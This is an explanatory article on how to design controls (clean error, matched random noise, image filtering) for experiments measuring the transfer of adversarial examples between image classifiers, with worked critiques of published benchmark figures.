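# Controls and Sanity Checks in Experiments on the Transfer of Adversarial Examples

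## What a transfer experiment measures and why it needs controls

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The alteration, or perturbation, can be too faint for a person to see. An attacker normally computes it from the internals of one model, called the surrogate model. The altered image often misleads other models too, even those with a different design and different training data, and researchers call this the transfer of adversarial examples. The victim model is the one that receives the finished image. In a strict transfer attack, the attacker has used neither the victim's gradients nor its answers.

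Attackers can seldom inspect the system they want to mislead, so transfer gives them a way to attack it. Transfer also interests people who study what networks learn, because two separately trained networks that fail on the same altered image may have learned something in common. Both lines of work measure the share of altered images that the victim gets wrong. This share is easy to misread because the victim can get an image wrong for reasons unrelated to the surrogate. Controls are additional test conditions that help distinguish these reasons.

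### One experiment from start to finish

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than one hundred transfer attacks and set up a common test for them. The test uses 1,000 photographs with known correct labels, compatible with ImageNet (a large public collection of labelled images) and resized to 224 by 224 pixels. The usual surrogate is ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The victims include VGG-16, also convolutional, and ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different architecture.

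The perturbation budget, ε, is 16/255. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, so no value may change by more than 16. This limits the L∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the size of the largest change, regardless of how many values change.

The simplest way to spend the budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

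$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, f the surrogate, and L the loss, a number that grows as the surrogate's answer gets worse. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel value by the full ε in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model. In a model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε, and a colour image of this size has about 150,000 inputs.

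Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α where FGSM takes one large one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^{t}), y)\right)\right)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from many random starting points inside the budget. Wang and colleagues start from the unaltered image and take ten steps of 1.6/255, a variant known as iterated FGSM. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider the two attacks nearly identical apart from the random start. PGD has become the standard benchmark attack for testing defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation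 Models* (2025).

The experimenter then saves the perturbed images, loads them into the victim with whatever scaling that model expects, and records its answers. With g for the victim, the transfer rate of an untargeted attack (one that succeeds with any wrong answer) is

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\text{number of perturbed images with } g(x^{adv}) \neq y}{\text{number of perturbed images}}$$

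For a targeted attack, an image counts only if the victim gives it a particular wrong label chosen in advance. The same ratio computed on the surrogate is the white-box success rate.

Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and found white-box success rates of 49.2% for FGSM and 99.6% for its iterated version. But FGSM transferred better to the victim models, causing errors on 54.6% of images for VGG-16 and 11.9% for ViT, compared with 36.5% and 7.5% for the iterated attack. An attack's success on the surrogate is therefore a poor guide to how well it transfers.

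Researchers do not all count the same images when they measure transfer. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers count an image only if the model classified the original correctly, while some do not require this. The formal definition in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) includes every image on which the victim's answer changes, but the paper's experiments count misclassified images. Suppose the victim labels a photograph of a cat "dog" both before and after the attack. This counts as a success under the formula above but not under the formal definition, because the victim's answer did not change. If the perturbation instead changes the label from "dog" to "cat", it counts as a transfer under the formal definition even though the victim is now right.

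### Four sources of an error

One detail in the FGSM figures is odd. VGG-16 errs more often (54.6%) than ResNet-50 (49.2%), the model on which Wang and colleagues computed the perturbation. Part of the explanation may be that a single large step overshoots on the surrogate, since the iterated attack found far better perturbations inside the same budget. But VGG-16 may also have made more errors to begin with, or it may simply cope badly with disturbed images. The transfer rate cannot decide between these. In general, an error on a perturbed image can have any of four sources:

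- The victim already made the error. It misclassifies the untouched image, goes on misclassifying the perturbed one, and the attack has contributed nothing. The rate of such errors before any perturbation is the clean error.
- The perturbation damages the image in a general way, as blur or static would. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, show how far this can go. They added heavy random noise (standard deviation 1, on pixel values from 0 to 1) to handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and accuracy fell to 51% without anyone having aimed at any model.
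- The two models share a weakness. The perturbation moves the image in a direction to which both respond wrongly, and the attacker could find that direction on the surrogate because the victim has it too.
- The code is faulty. If a script swaps the colour channels or rescales the pixels twice between saving and loading, the victim sees a different image from the one the experimenter meant to test.

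Most papers that claim transfer mean that the models share a weakness, but clean errors and general damage also raise the measured rate. Software faults can raise or lower it. Carlini and colleagues, writing about tests of defences, warn that attacks very often fail only because someone applied them with a correctable error. These four sources also overlap, since an image that the model would have misclassified under plain noise may also lie in a shared weak direction. Nobody can therefore tell from the transfer rate alone how much each source contributed.

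### Negative controls, positive controls and comparison attacks

Laboratory scientists have long used controls to detect this kind of problem. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a screening test for compounds that stop bacteria from forming a biofilm, a protective layer. Some wells on the plate receive a candidate compound, others receive an antibiotic known to block the biofilm completely, and others receive nothing. If the biofilm grows in the wells with the antibiotic, or fails to grow in the untreated wells, something is wrong with the plate and the results for the candidates are unreliable.

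The wells without a compound are a negative control, a condition that should show no effect if the proposed explanation is right. In a transfer experiment, the usual negative control is random noise of the same size as the attack, because noise carries no information about the surrogate. The antibiotic wells are a positive control, a condition that must show an effect if the experiment works. White-box success can serve as the positive control in a transfer experiment. If the saved images no longer fool the surrogate they were made on, the experimenter can't conclude anything about the victim from a low transfer rate.

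A comparison attack is an existing attack against which researchers measure a new one. Unlike a control that should have no effect, it can have an effect of its own. Hunter and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with coffee. To learn what caffeine does to blood pressure, one compares ordinary coffee with decaffeinated coffee. The decaffeinated coffee may well raise blood pressure a little, because it serves as the baseline for measuring caffeine's effect and not as a check on the equipment.

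Much of the literature uses the word "baseline" for all of these comparisons. Suppose an abstract reads: "Our attack fools the victim on 46% of images, against 40% for the baseline." If the baseline is an older attack, the new one is six points better, but the reader still does not know whether either exploits a shared weakness. If the baseline is random noise of matched size, the new attack has nearly failed, because noise does almost as much harm without a surrogate. If the baseline is a published attack, re-run to check that the experimenters' code reproduces its published 40%, it is a positive control. The match suggests that the code works but is irrelevant to the merits of the new attack. Real papers also use the word in different ways. Szegedy and colleagues list clean errors "to provide a baseline", whereas Wang and colleagues use "baselines" for established attacks that new ones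 ought to beat.

Controls also have limits, which epidemiologists have discussed at length. *Negative controls* points out that a negative control may lack both specificity and sensitivity. An unexpected effect can come from a bias other than the suspected one, and a null result can come from two biases that cancel. Both problems can occur in transfer experiments. For example, if random noise produces many errors, the victim may be fragile, or the loading script may be broken. *Negative controls and how to use them* therefore asks researchers to state the suspected bias and its expected direction beforehand. For the noise control, they would write down before the run that general damage would inflate the transfer rate and that a high error rate under noise would count as evidence of this bias.

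### A security claim and a scientific claim

The controls an experiment needs depend on what the researchers want to conclude. In their discussion of defences, Carlini and colleagues argue that someone guarding a spam filter against real attackers should run a different evaluation from someone measuring the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision system. Researchers studying transfer often present two separate claims as one.

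"These images fool the victim" is a security claim, so the outcome matters more than the mechanism. Papernot and colleagues attacked image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, and reported misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94% after 800 queries to each. (They trained their surrogate on the victim's own answers, so this is not transfer in the strict sense.) Those errors would concern the operator of such a service even if some of them came from general damage to the images. The claim does need checks for errors that the service also makes on untouched images, which give the attacker nothing, and for errors that arise only from a fault in the researchers' script, which would not occur in the field. A noise control is also informative. If noise alone worked about as well, the claim would still hold, but an attacker would need no surrogate, which would make the threat broader and probably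 change the best defence.

A weakness shared by two models could explain why adversarial examples transfer between them, but so could general damage to the inputs. Papernot and colleagues also report that a decision tree (a model built from a sequence of yes-or-no tests on single input values) misclassified 87.42% of the digits that they had perturbed to mislead a logistic regression. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the two models share a weakness or the decision tree would fail after any change of that size. To test for a shared weakness, a control has to keep the damage but remove the fit to the surrogate, which here is the logistic regression.

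Goodfellow and colleagues made an early version of the scientific claim. They proposed that networks trained on the same task learn roughly the weights that a linear classifier would learn, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights is aligned with the other's. They tested this by comparing which wrong labels the models chose. On digits that a deep network got wrong, a shallow softmax classifier gave the same wrong label in 54.6% of cases, and a radial-basis-function network, a much less linear model, did so in only 16.0%. They warn that this gap is largely due to differing error rates. Among digits that both models in a pair got wrong, agreement was 84.6% for the softmax classifier and 54.3% for the radial-basis-function network. A gap remains, but changing which images were counted more than tripled the second figure.

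Different pairs of models may also share different weaknesses. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that the gradients of several large ImageNet models are orthogonal to each other, which counts against aligned weights as the explanation. They also found that the models' decision boundaries, the surfaces at which the answer changes, line up well. "Shared weakness" therefore covers several hypotheses, and a high transfer rate doesn't show which one is correct.

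### The first reports of transfer

The procedure was in use before it became well known in deep learning. Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied how a malicious PDF file can evade a malware detector in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first published in 2013). In their "limited knowledge" scenario, the attacker knows the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. She collects separate samples from the same source, trains a surrogate on them and uses its gradient to modify the file within a maximum distance from the original. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), the attack was highly successful against support vector machines with a surrogate dataset a fifth the size of the training data, in as few as five modifications. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, therefore disputes the belief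 that adversarial machine learning began in 2014.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) credits Szegedy and colleagues with showing transfer between neural networks. They searched for the smallest perturbation that made a network misclassify a digit, then fed the perturbed digits to other networks. In their most demanding test, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. Networks A and B, which differ in layer sizes, were trained on one half. Network C has the same design as A but was trained on the other half, so A and C share no training images. The table gives each network's error on the test digits.

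| Change to the test digits | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean error) | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Perturbation computed on A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Perturbation computed on B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Perturbation computed on C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
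| Perturbation from A, amplified to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Perturbation from B, amplified to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Perturbation from C, amplified to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |

The first transfer results for deep networks included clean error rates and a comparison with Gaussian noise. At the original size, the perturbation from A raises the error of C to 5.9%, against 2.4% under noise. The difference is real but small, and attributing all 5.9% to transfer would overstate the effect considerably. After amplification, the error is 43%, against 2.7% under Gaussian noise of the same strength, so clean error and noise explain only a small part of it.

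An earlier experiment in the same paper shows why error on perturbed images has to be compared with error on clean ones. Szegedy and colleagues tested perturbed training digits across six models, one of which was a linear classifier that they had deliberately handicapped with extreme regularisation. This classifier got 21.2% of the clean training digits wrong and 21.1% of the digits perturbed to fool a network with two hidden layers, so its errors on the perturbed digits are not evidence of transfer. Its error under mild noise was even lower, at 18.3%, so differences of two or three points in these results probably mean little. Liu and colleagues, who studied transfer on ImageNet three years later, avoided the problem by testing only on 100 images that all five of their models classified correctly.

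## Clean errors and the choice of test images

The simplest control in a transfer experiment is the clean error, which is the victim model's error rate on the unperturbed test images. The experimenter measures it with the same script that will later load the perturbed images. This takes one pass through the victim, but one of the largest benchmarks in the field omits it.

### Raw and conditional transfer rates

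The raw transfer rate counts every image that the victim gets wrong after the attack, including those it got wrong before. The conditional transfer rate starts from the images that the victim first got right and gives the share of them that it then gets wrong. To compute it, the experimenter compares the victim's two answers image by image, which sorts the test set into four groups:

| | Wrong after the attack | Right after the attack |
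|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | Fooled (F) | Unaffected (U) |
| Wrong before the attack | Persistent error (P) | Repaired (R) |

Let each letter stand for a share of all test images. The clean error is then c = P + R, the raw rate is r = F + P, and

$$\text{conditional rate} = \frac{F}{1-c} = \frac{r - c + R}{1 - c}$$

Suppose a victim has a clean error of 38% and a raw transfer rate of 40%. If all its clean errors persist under the attack, R is zero and the attack causes new errors on 2 of every 100 images. The victim classified 62 of those 100 correctly without the attack, so the conditional rate is 2/62, or 3.2%, far below the raw rate.

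This rate depends on the assumption that clean errors persist under attack. If the perturbation repaired five of the old mistakes, the attack must have caused seven new ones to reach the same total, and the conditional rate would be 11.3%. Repairs do occur. The handicapped linear classifier that Szegedy and colleagues tested did better under mild noise than on clean digits, so the noise must have repaired at least 2.9% of the digits. Repairs should be rarer under an untargeted attack, which pushes images away from the correct label. Setting R to zero is therefore a reasonable first estimate when a paper reports only totals, and it gives the lowest possible conditional rate for a given clean error. Calculating the exact rate requires the classifier's answers for each image.

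Clean errors hardly affect the measured success rate of targeted attacks. A mistake on an untouched image can count as a targeted success only if the wrong label is the one the attacker chose, and ImageNet classifiers usually have 1,000 labels. The matching control is to count the untouched images to which the victim already gives the target label, a number that should be close to zero.

### A victim that seems to fail 40% of the time

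Wang and colleagues use the raw rate throughout their 2026 benchmark. One of their victims is a network hardened by adversarial training, in which the network learns to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. Against this victim, FGSM scores 40.0%, iterated FGSM 39.7%, and MI-FGSM, a version that carries momentum from one step to the next, 40.6%.

Taken at face value, these scores mean that the adversarially trained network is more than three times as vulnerable to FGSM as the undefended ViT, which fails on 11.9% of images, even though adversarial training is supposed to reduce vulnerability. The adversarially trained network's scores also hardly depend on the attack. LTP, which trains a second network to generate perturbations, causes it to fail on 41.1% of images, and iterated FGSM on 39.7%. On VGG-16, the same two attacks cause failures on 99.8% and 36.5% of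 images.

A high clean error would explain both oddities, but Wang and colleagues do not report clean error for any victim. For this one, they cite the training method that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used in *Fast is better than free* to train two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. The clean error was 39.1% for the network trained against perturbations of up to 2/255 and 44.6% for the one trained against 4/255. Wang and colleagues do not specify which network they used. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), another transfer study, used the 4/255 network and called that budget the most common one on ImageNet.

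Neither figure comes from the benchmark's 1,000 photographs, so neither can simply be subtracted from the scores under attack. A clean error of 44.6% would exceed those scores. If the benchmark used that network, its photographs are probably easier than ImageNet as a whole. The lowest untargeted score against this victim is 38.4%, from an attack called ADA. If ADA corrected none of the victim's errors, the clean error on these images is at most 38.4%.

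The clean error could still be lower, and every attack could add a similar amount of damage. The table below gives the conditional rates for three hypothetical values of the clean error, assuming that every image the victim misclassifies before an attack is also misclassified after it. It includes DRA, an attack that first fine-tunes the surrogate and has the highest untargeted score against this victim.

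| Attack | Raw rate | Conditional rate if clean error is 30% | If 35% | If 38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.0% | 14.3% | 7.7% | 3.2% |
| Iterated FGSM | 39.7% | 13.9% | 7.2% | 2.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 15.1% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 58.3% | 55.1% | 52.9% |

Whichever clean error one assumes, DRA fools this victim on more than half of the images that the victim classified correctly before the attack. For the three simple attacks, that share changes fourfold or fivefold depending on the assumed clean error, and the published figures of Wong and colleagues support the values at the right-hand end of the table. Most of the 40% is probably mistakes that the victim makes without any attack. Someone with the victim and the 1,000 photographs could check this in a few minutes by measuring the clean error.

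The network is vulnerable to direct attack. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD on their 4/255 network, with the same budget and ten random restarts, its error rose from 44.6% to 69.8%. The simple transfer attacks have four times that budget but seem to cause almost no additional error, which suggests that perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 mostly fail to exploit this network's weaknesses.

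Clean errors also raise the benchmark's averages. Wang and colleagues average each attack over thirteen models. Two victims contribute 5.1 points of iterated FGSM's 27.7% average: the adversarially trained one and one defended by randomised smoothing (a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote). The smoothed victim's scores are also nearly the same for the three simple attacks, at 26.8%, 26.2% and 27.4%. A constant surplus does not change the ranking of attacks, but it makes weak attacks look closer to strong ones than they are.

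### The targeted scores and one outlier

Targeted attacks provide a partial check, because a clean error rarely happens to be the target class. Of the 25 targeted results that Wang and colleagues list against the adversarially trained victim, 24 are between 0.0% and 0.3%. Such low rates fit the idea that the untargeted scores consist mostly of clean errors, but they are weak evidence for it, because general damage to an image would also cause wrong answers that seldom match the target.

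The remaining result, 45.2%, belongs to OPS, an attack introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025). OPS averages the surrogate's gradient over many randomly transformed and slightly shifted copies of the image. It is among the strongest untargeted attacks in the benchmark, with 60.9% against the same victim, so some advantage over other targeted attacks would not be surprising, but a jump from 0.3% to 45.2% is much harder to accept.

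The other scores in the row are just as strange. Targeted OPS scores 36.3% against randomised smoothing and 39.1% against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model. The other targeted attacks in the table reach at most 0.1% and 2.9% against these defences. Against the seven undefended victims other than the surrogate, OPS scores between 13.0% and 34.3%, lower than against any of the five defended ones. The order is reversed on most victims for untargeted OPS, which scores at least 90.6% against every undefended model but 60.9% against the adversarially trained one.

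Wang and colleagues do not explain the row, and their text contradicts it, since they conclude that all the targeted attacks have limited effect on defences. One possible cause is that any wrong answer counted as a success on the defended victims, instead of only the target label. The five scores are consistent with this, because each lies within the range of untargeted scores on the same victim, but nothing in the paper confirms it. The algorithm that Guo and colleagues print in the original work is untargeted and works from the true label, so it offers little help. The outlier also affects the ranking, since OPS comes third among the nine targeted attacks in its table when averaged over all thirteen models, but sixth over the eight undefended models, which include the surrogate. Until someone reruns the experiment, the 45.2% should not serve as evidence that targeted attacks transfer to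 adversarially trained networks.

### The clean-correct subset

Many experimenters exclude clean errors by testing only on the clean-correct subset, the images on which every model in the comparison is correct before the attack. On this subset, P and R are both zero for every victim, so the raw and conditional rates are equal and no correction is needed.

The 100 images that Liu and colleagues used were such a subset. Two years later, *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) drew 5,000 ImageNet images for each experiment from those that all the examined models classified correctly. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind the benchmark, apply the rule to whole systems, including some that answer questions about a picture. They use an image only if every system answers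 correctly, and they say they do this to avoid counting existing errors as successful attacks.

A looser practice is to pick images that the models mostly classify correctly. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) uses 1,000 images that its models classify "with an accuracy of nearly 100%", and counts successes over all of them. If the clean error is 1% for each victim, a raw success rate of 40% becomes a conditional rate of 39.4%, and the difference hardly matters. But the victims include adversarially trained models and seven other defences, and the paper describes the accuracy of them all with that one phrase. Readers would need the clean error for each victim to know whether the most error-prone one also comes near 100%.

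Testing only on images that every model classifies correctly may understate the transfer rate on ordinary images. The images in this subset are mostly clear photographs of typical objects, which the models probably classify by a wide margin, so an attack has to perturb them more to change the answer. Clean errors bias the rate in the opposite direction. The subset can also still contain fragile images, because a model may classify an image correctly by such a small margin that almost any disturbance, including random noise, changes the answer.

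Each additional model can also shrink the subset of images that every model classifies correctly. Suppose ten models each have a clean error of 20%. The subset contains 80% of the test set if they all fail on the same images, but only about 11% (0.8¹⁰) if their errors are independent. Real models fall between these two cases because some images are hard for all of them. The subset also can't be larger than the set of images that the least accurate model classifies correctly. If the 4/255 network of Wong and colleagues is included, the subset can contain at most 55.45% of the images on which they measured its accuracy.

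When a study tests only on images that all its models classify correctly, the transfer rate between two of them depends on which other models are included. Suppose a victim model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack fools it on 360 of those, a rate of 40%. Adding an unrelated third model that classifies only 600 of the 900 correctly reduces the test set to those 600. If the attack fools the victim on 200 of them, the rate for the original pair drops to 33.3%, though neither the attack nor the victim has changed. Two papers that both report results "on correctly classified images" may therefore disagree even if both are correct.

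Experimenters can instead compute the conditional rate separately for each victim, using all the images that victim classifies correctly. This keeps more images, and the rate no longer depends on other models. But each victim is then tested on a different set, and a weak model's set is smaller and probably easier than a strong model's. The common subset is therefore usually better for comparing victims, while the separate rate is usually better for estimating how vulnerable a single victim is. Reporting both requires no further experiments once the predictions for each image are available.

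### Keeping only the images that fooled the surrogate

Some studies apply a second filter and discard every perturbed image that failed to fool the surrogate, on the grounds that an image that doesn't work on the model it was made for has nothing to transfer. This changes what the transfer rate estimates, from how often an attack on the surrogate makes the victim fail to how often the victim fails given that the surrogate has failed.

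The transfer rate over all images can differ greatly from the rate over only those that fooled the surrogate. Suppose an attack fools its surrogate on 50 images out of 1,000, and 40 of those also fool the victim. The filtered rate is 80%, but the unfiltered rate is only 4%. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021) counts only images that the classifier got right originally and whose perturbed versions fooled it. For some attacks no image met both conditions, so the transfer rate was undefined. The filter also did not exclude images with general damage. The highest rates in the study came from attacks that changed pixels by nearly the maximum possible amount, and the paper describes many of the resulting images as just noise.

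The filter is especially awkward when the attacks differ in white-box success. In the 2026 benchmark, FGSM fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 492 of the 1,000 images and VGG-16 on 546. The filtered rate for VGG-16 could be anywhere from 7.7% to 100%, depending on how much these two groups overlap. For iterated FGSM, which fools the surrogate on 996 images, the filtered rate must be between 36.2% and 36.6%, almost the same as the unfiltered 36.5%. A filtered comparison would test FGSM on about half of the images, probably the more fragile ones, and iterated FGSM on nearly all of them.

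The filtered rate is useful for an attacker who can send any image, since she may test her images on the surrogate first and discard the failures. It is also useful for studying whether a weakness found in one model exists in another. The unfiltered rate is the relevant one for someone who needs a particular photograph to be misread, because she can't switch to another image. A paper that filters should also report how many images remained.

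Wang, Zheng and colleagues adjust for white-box success without discarding images. They divide the transfer rate by the success rate of the same attack computed directly on the victim, so that a robust victim does not make every surrogate look bad. Division makes clean errors more harmful, because they count as successes in both rates. With a clean error of 38%, a transfer rate of 40% and a direct success rate of 70%, the quotient is 57%. If all the clean errors persist under both attacks, removing them from both rates leaves 2/32, or about 6%. Computing both rates only on images that the victim classifies correctly when clean prevents this inflation.

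### Accuracy in place of a success rate

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, faced the problem of the changing subset when they built TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 transfer attacks. They chose 5,000 ImageNet images at random from those that all their victims classify correctly, and said they would publish the file names so that others could use the same set. They report the victims' accuracy on the perturbed images rather than a success rate. They argue that a reasonable success rate often requires all victims to classify the original images correctly. Anyone who added a new victim later would have to check the images again, drop those it misclassifies and recompute the old results. Reporting accuracy on a fixed list of images lets others add a victim without these steps.

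The choice makes no arithmetical difference for the original victims, because their clean accuracy on the 5,000 images is 100%. All their errors on the adversarial images therefore appeared with the perturbation. When Li and colleagues attacked with iterated FGSM from a ResNet-50 at a budget of 8/255, the victims' average accuracy was 87.79%, an average transfer rate of 12.21%.

A victim model added later was not used to choose the images, so it may misclassify some of them even without an attack. If its accuracy under attack is 80%, the 20% it misclassifies can include these clean errors, as in a raw transfer rate. Reporting accuracy makes it easier to extend the results to new victims, but each new victim's accuracy on the 5,000 unperturbed images has to be reported as well.

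## Random noise of the same size

Almost any small change to some images will make the victim misclassify them, even though it classifies the originals correctly. To find out how often this happens, experimenters replace the attack's perturbation with random noise of the same size and run the noisy images through the victim. The resulting error rate shows how often the victim would have failed without a real attack.

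### Why noise should do little

Suppose that the victim behaves linearly near the image. Its margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of the closest rival, and it makes an error once the margin drops below zero. Let g be the gradient of this margin with respect to the n pixel values. A perturbation δ then changes the margin by

$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \delta_i$$

A gradient-sign attack on the victim itself moves every value by ε in the direction that lowers the margin. All the terms have the same sign, and the margin falls by ε times the L1 norm of g, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Random-sign noise also moves every value by ε, but a coin toss decides each direction. Most of the terms then cancel. The average change is zero, and its standard deviation is ε times the L2 norm of g, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The attack is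 therefore stronger than typical noise by the factor

$$\frac{\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1}{\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

where the approximation holds if the entries of g look like draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which gives a factor of about 310. The factor can't exceed √n, or 388, which it reaches when all entries have the same size. It falls to 1 if the whole gradient sits on a single value.

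Real gradients are somewhat more concentrated than Gaussian ones. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attacked small networks along the gradient and published the average L1 and L2 norms of the successful perturbations. They used photographs from CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 values each, so the formula predicts an L1-to-L2 ratio of 44. Dividing their average L1 norms by their average L2 norms gives 31 to 35. The same proportional shortfall on ImageNet would reduce the predicted ratio from 310 to roughly 230.

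In a transfer attack, the attacker has only the surrogate's gradient, h. If h is unrelated to the victim's gradient, g, a step along the signs of h affects the victim just as random-sign noise would. If the entries of the two gradients are Gaussian with correlation ρ, the step lowers the victim's margin on average by ρ times the full effect of a direct attack. A correlation of 0.02 therefore shifts the margin by about six standard deviations of the noise. Liu and colleagues found the gradients of large ImageNet models to be orthogonal, but an attack can still do far better than noise when the gradients look nearly orthogonal.

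### Where the linear account fails

Sutton and colleagues prove a related result for noise of a fixed L2 length. They place an image at distance d from a flat decision boundary and draw the noisy version uniformly from a ball of radius r around it. The chance that the noise carries the image across the boundary is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

For an image with 150,528 values and noise that reaches ten times as far as the boundary, this is less than 1 in 10³²⁸.

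This bound does not carry over directly to the usual L∞ budget, as Sutton and colleagues warn. If every pixel value may change by ε, the L2 length of the noise grows with √n. Random-sign noise then moves the image towards or away from a flat boundary by an amount with standard deviation ε, regardless of the number of pixels. At a budget of 16/255, the noise has a 2% chance of pushing an image across a boundary at an L2 distance of about 0.13. The attack gets stronger relative to this noise as the number of pixels grows.

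The experiments in the same paper mostly agree with the theory. For each image, Sutton and colleagues looked for the shortest successful perturbation along the gradient, then drew 2,000 random perturbations with L2 norms of up to ten times that length. On ImageNet, at least one of the 2,000 changed the label for 2.5% of the attackable images with a ResNet-50 and 1.4% with a VGG-19. On CIFAR-10, where the dimension is much lower, the median figure for test images was 40.57%, but it fell to 0.17% when the noise was limited to twice the length of the attack.

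If the attack's length is taken as the true distance to the boundary, even 2.5% is far more than a flat boundary allows. But the attack searched in only one direction, so the nearest boundary may be closer. For the theorem to allow even one expected error in 2,000 draws, the true distance would have to be at most about two thirds of the attack's length on CIFAR-10 and a tenth of it on ImageNet. That is easy to believe for CIFAR-10, but for ImageNet either the attack was very inefficient on those images or the boundary isn't flat.

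Curvature also gives noise an effect that does not average out. If H contains the second derivatives of the margin, random-sign noise changes the margin on average by

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_{ii}$$

to second order. Each term may be tiny, but if most are negative, they add up over 150,000 values and the noise steadily lowers the margin. There is good evidence that networks are not linear over a budget of 16/255. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, iterated FGSM fooled the surrogate about twice as often as single-step FGSM, a gap that would be hard to explain if one gradient described the whole region.

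Random noise can also often cause errors on images that lie very close to the decision boundary. Sutton and colleagues construct a second model in which two classes touch. As the dimension grows, the chance that noise of fixed L2 length causes an error does not fall to zero, because typical images lie closer and closer to the boundary.

The error rate under noise therefore has to be measured for each victim. Carlini and colleagues, citing Fawzi and colleagues (2016), note that adversarially robust models tend to resist random noise better than standard ones. But a model that resists random noise is not necessarily adversarially robust. When Sutton and colleagues trained networks on images with large random noise, the networks remained about as vulnerable to attack and lost much of their accuracy. To test general robustness, Carlini and colleagues recommend Gaussian noise of increasing strength,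 citing Ford and colleagues (2019). In a transfer experiment, the same test shows whether the chosen budget is near the point where the victim starts to fail under any disturbance.

Many papers assume that random noise is weak without measuring its effect. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) start from an existing adversarial example and strengthen its effect on a middle layer of the surrogate. They justify this starting point by saying it "still transfers far better than random noise would", but the main paper contains no noise condition. They are probably right, because their momentum attack on a ResNet-18 reduced a DenseNet-121's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.6% to 35.1%, and noise would have to cause a 60.5-point drop to match that. Settling the point would have required only one more pass through each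 victim.

### Types of noise and how to match their size

"Noise with ε = 16/255" can describe several distributions with the same L∞ limit but different L2 norms. Random-sign noise sets every value to +ε or −ε. Uniform noise draws each value evenly from the range −ε to +ε, which gives it 1/√3, or 58%, of the L2 norm of sign noise. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the experimenter has to clip it at ε, and its L2 norm then depends on the standard deviation before clipping. The table gives typical values for a 224 by 224 colour image with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

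| Noise with an L∞ limit of 16/255 | Typical L2 norm | Relative to sign noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random sign | 24.3 | 100% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation ε, clipped at ε | 17.5 | 72% |
| Uniform | 14.1 | 58% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation ε/2, clipped at ε | 11.7 | 48% |

Uniform noise with the same L∞ bound as FGSM has only 58% of the attack's L2 norm, and in the linear model its effect on the margin shrinks in the same proportion. Size alone could therefore explain part of the difference in error rates.

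How the noise should be matched in size to the adversarial perturbation depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a surrogate helps an attacker with a budget of ε, the noise should use the whole budget. Random-sign noise does this by moving every value up or down by ε, so no perturbation within the budget has a larger L2 norm. It is also almost exactly the same size as an FGSM perturbation, which moves nearly every value by ε.

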